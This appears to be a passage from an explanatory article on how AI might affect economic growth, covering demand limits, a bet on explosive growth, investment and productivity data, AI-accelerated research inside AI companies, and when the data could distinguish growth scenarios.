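Most growth models assume that people buy whatever the economy can produce, so the two conditions about demand need more explanation. Statisticians measure growth in real GDP by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If automated products make up half of spending and grow by 20 per cent a year while everything else grows by 1 per cent, GDP grows by 10.5 per cent. Once their share has fallen to a tenth, GDP grows by only 2.9 per cent at the same growth rates.

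In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards goods and services that people value because of the human who provides them. He compares this with the move of 40 per cent of American workers from farms into factories and offices. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a related argument in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy. Printing and electricity transformed the economy, but printing is now about 0.5 per cent of British GDP and electricity generation about 2 per cent. The working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to less than half a second in the late twentieth.

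Coyle thinks growth comes from meeting needs people still have, so a problem stops adding to growth once technology has solved it. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, and relationships, trust and hand-made things to become relatively more valuable.

The history supports Coyle on AI's eventual share of spending. It is weaker evidence against a period of very fast growth, because a technology can raise output a great deal before its share of spending becomes small. American factories had their best decade of productivity growth in the 1920s, while they were switching to electric motors. Some large needs, such as housing and care for the elderly, are also far from met, and robots that could help with them would have plenty of customers. Coyle's argument applies most strongly to AI that only produces more text, images and software.

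Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, which raises the question of who could afford the output. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. People who own a lot of capital usually save more of any extra income than workers do.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has published simulations of what could follow. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, leaving a smaller consumer market to reward further innovation. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), which draws on his work, describes how growth might then stall. In this scenario, firms expect the market for AI-produced goods to shrink, so they don't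 automate the next task, even though the technology would allow it. In the accompanying simulation, some households spend a larger share of any extra income than others.

Total consumption can grow even as its share of output falls. Suppose workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners of capital spend 50 per cent. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, as in the extreme scenario, consumption falls from 74 to 68 per cent of output. But output is 32 per cent higher, so total consumption is 22 per cent higher than without AI. Under these assumptions, firms would still have a growing market to invest for. Demand would become the binding constraint only if workers lost income much faster than output grew, or if owners saved nearly everything they gained.

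After working through several models in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas concludes that the conditions needed for output to shrink are probably too unrealistic, but he still thinks weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the host argues that a widely read scenario of "ghost GDP", in which output rises while labour income almost vanishes, is not coherent as a model. Governments can also respond by taxing capital income and paying the money to households, though firms might automate before a legislature agrees to this.

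### A bet on 15 per cent

According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho have bet money against Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill that American output per person will not grow by 15 per cent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

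Moll and Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet is fair if the chance of explosive growth is 20 per cent. Someone who thinks such growth unlikely, but gives it a 25 per cent chance, would therefore still take MacAskill's side. The winnings would be worth less in a world where everyone had suddenly become much richer, which is a reason to require a higher chance before betting on fast growth. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to charity.

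In the extreme scenario, output per person grows by about 16 per cent in the year to 2030, just enough for MacAskill to win the bet. But Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth. Output per person could grow by 14 per cent a year for seven years, reaching two and a half times its starting level, without meeting the bet's condition.

### Growth from building and growth from use

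American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 per cent over the previous quarter, according to official figures reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). The government had revised its estimate upwards, partly because of AI-related business investment and partly because of consumer spending.

Building a data centre raises GDP even if no one later finds a good use for it, because GDP counts new buildings and equipment when firms buy them. Suppose firms raise their spending on data centres from 2 to 3 per cent of GDP within a year. If domestic producers supply everything and no other spending falls, this adds a percentage point to growth that year. Spending has to rise again, to about 4 per cent of GDP, to add another point the next year. If half the equipment comes from abroad, the effect is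 half as large, because GDP excludes imports.

Using AI adds to growth differently, by letting people produce more per hour of work. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) found that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Erik Brynjolfsson had interpreted his estimate of 2.7 per cent for 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase", when earlier investment in AI begins to raise productivity, though he told Fortune that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Growth of 2.1 per cent is above the previous decade's average of 1.4 per cent, but it isn't the acceleration that large gains from AI would bring.

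Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026. They found a sharp rise in data centre investment but only small effects on productivity across the economy. Productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI had spread, so other causes probably explain most of the increase. Effects on jobs were also small, and mixed. Most firms used AI either not very intensively or not at all.

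The investment has contributed to inflation. Carollo and colleagues report that rising prices for memory chips, other data-centre inputs and software were together enough to increase overall inflation. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

The rest of the world shows the same imbalance between investment and productivity. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that IMF head Kristalina Georgieva credits AI spending with supporting world growth and sees the largest gains among Asian hardware makers. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes an investment boom that relies increasingly on debt, while productivity gains remain uncertain and uneven. If lenders lose confidence before those gains appear, falling AI investment could reduce growth.

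Official statistics may also miss some of the growth. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues (2026) calculate for Epoch AI that official figures have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States from chips that it designs and other companies make. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028. The missing income comes from supplying AI hardware, so counting it would show little about whether the businesses that use AI are becoming more productive.

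Investment shows what AI companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that this investment implies a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030. Even the bottom of this range is well above the modest scenario's 1.6 per cent. But companies can be wrong, and one that fears losing its market to a rival may invest more than the industry's likely returns justify. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office also began assuming in its baseline that AI will raise output per worker, according to CSIS.

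### Research inside AI companies

A speed-up should appear first in AI research, because much of the work is code, computers can check many of the results, and AI companies need nobody's permission to reorganise their own laboratories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

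This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up its own development, because METR is independent of the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of the result. The result also covers only well-specified tasks, which suit AI better than deciding what to work on.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

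The tasks that agents fail at could limit the overall speed of research. If AI did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and at no cost, research could go at most 3.4 times as fast, according to Benjamin Jones's formula with σ at 0.5. The 46 per cent is OpenAI's figure and covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, so the present limit could be considerably lower. But agents doubled their success rate on these tasks in seven months, and the limit rises steeply as they take over the remaining tasks.

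Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

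These reports are hard to compare because METR measured how fast models improve, OpenAI counted completed tasks and Google used its own index of capability. Together they suggest a real but uneven speed-up, and the largest published figure is around twofold. That is a large change in about a year, and if it continues, AI could improve faster than the extreme scenario assumes. The rest of the economy may speed up less, because few other industries have work as easy to automate, or staff as eager to try, as AI companies do.

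### A drug that AI has already found

In medicine, a discovery can take years to reach the economy. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late stage of testing that usually comes before approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

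Approval would therefore come in late 2029 or 2030, around the end of the period the three scenarios cover. A much more intelligent AI released tomorrow could find more drugs like rentosertib, but it could not make the long-term effects of treatment appear any sooner in these patients. It might help recruit them, analyse the results or prepare the application. The drug may still fail, and we can't tell from one example how many others will follow. Even so, any drug that AI discovers in 2027 will contribute almost nothing to GDP by 2030 if it needs a similar series of trials.

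Mathematics is at the other extreme. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research. A proof is finished once mathematicians or computers have checked it, so AI can transform the field within months. But a proof adds nothing to measured output until someone uses it to make a product or improve a process.

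### When the data could tell the scenarios apart

In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists the symptoms of an AI take-off in the order he expects them: rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the relative value of cognitive work, robots that can build more robots, and, last, rapid economic growth. If he is right, unremarkable growth in 2026 is consistent with both the early stages of a transformation and AI never having much effect.

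Several other observations fit both possibilities. Small gains in productivity could mean that AI is not very useful, or that firms have not yet reorganised around it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, takes the second view. He argues, according to Zhao Ying of Wallstreetcn, that large companies must first invest in organising their data so that AI systems have the background information they need. Heavy investment in data centres could support a boom or prove to be an expensive mistake. Fast progress inside AI companies is also compatible with the modest scenario, if other businesses adopt the results slowly.

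The Anthropic Institute model shows why the 2026 figures can't settle the matter. Its estimates of AI use in mid-2026 imply that AI had raised American TFP by only 0.3 or 0.4 per cent in total since 2024, too little to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. Applying the same formula to the model's assumptions for later years gives approximate figures for those years.

| Start of year | Total rise in TFP from AI, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
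|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7% |
| 2030 | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

In the extreme scenario, AI adds nearly 2 percentage points to TFP growth during 2027, when growth without AI would be 1 per cent. A change of that size should be visible in the figures statisticians publish in 2028. The substantial scenario is much harder to distinguish from the modest one, because AI adds only about half a point in 2027 and a point in 2028, and productivity growth can vary that much for other reasons.

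Better measurements of how people use AI could give an earlier answer. By the start of 2028, AI does about 2 per cent of human work in the modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7 per cent in the extreme one. Nobody measures this share directly yet. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and 18 per cent said they did in late 2025, but a firm that uses it for one report a month counts the same as one that uses it all day.
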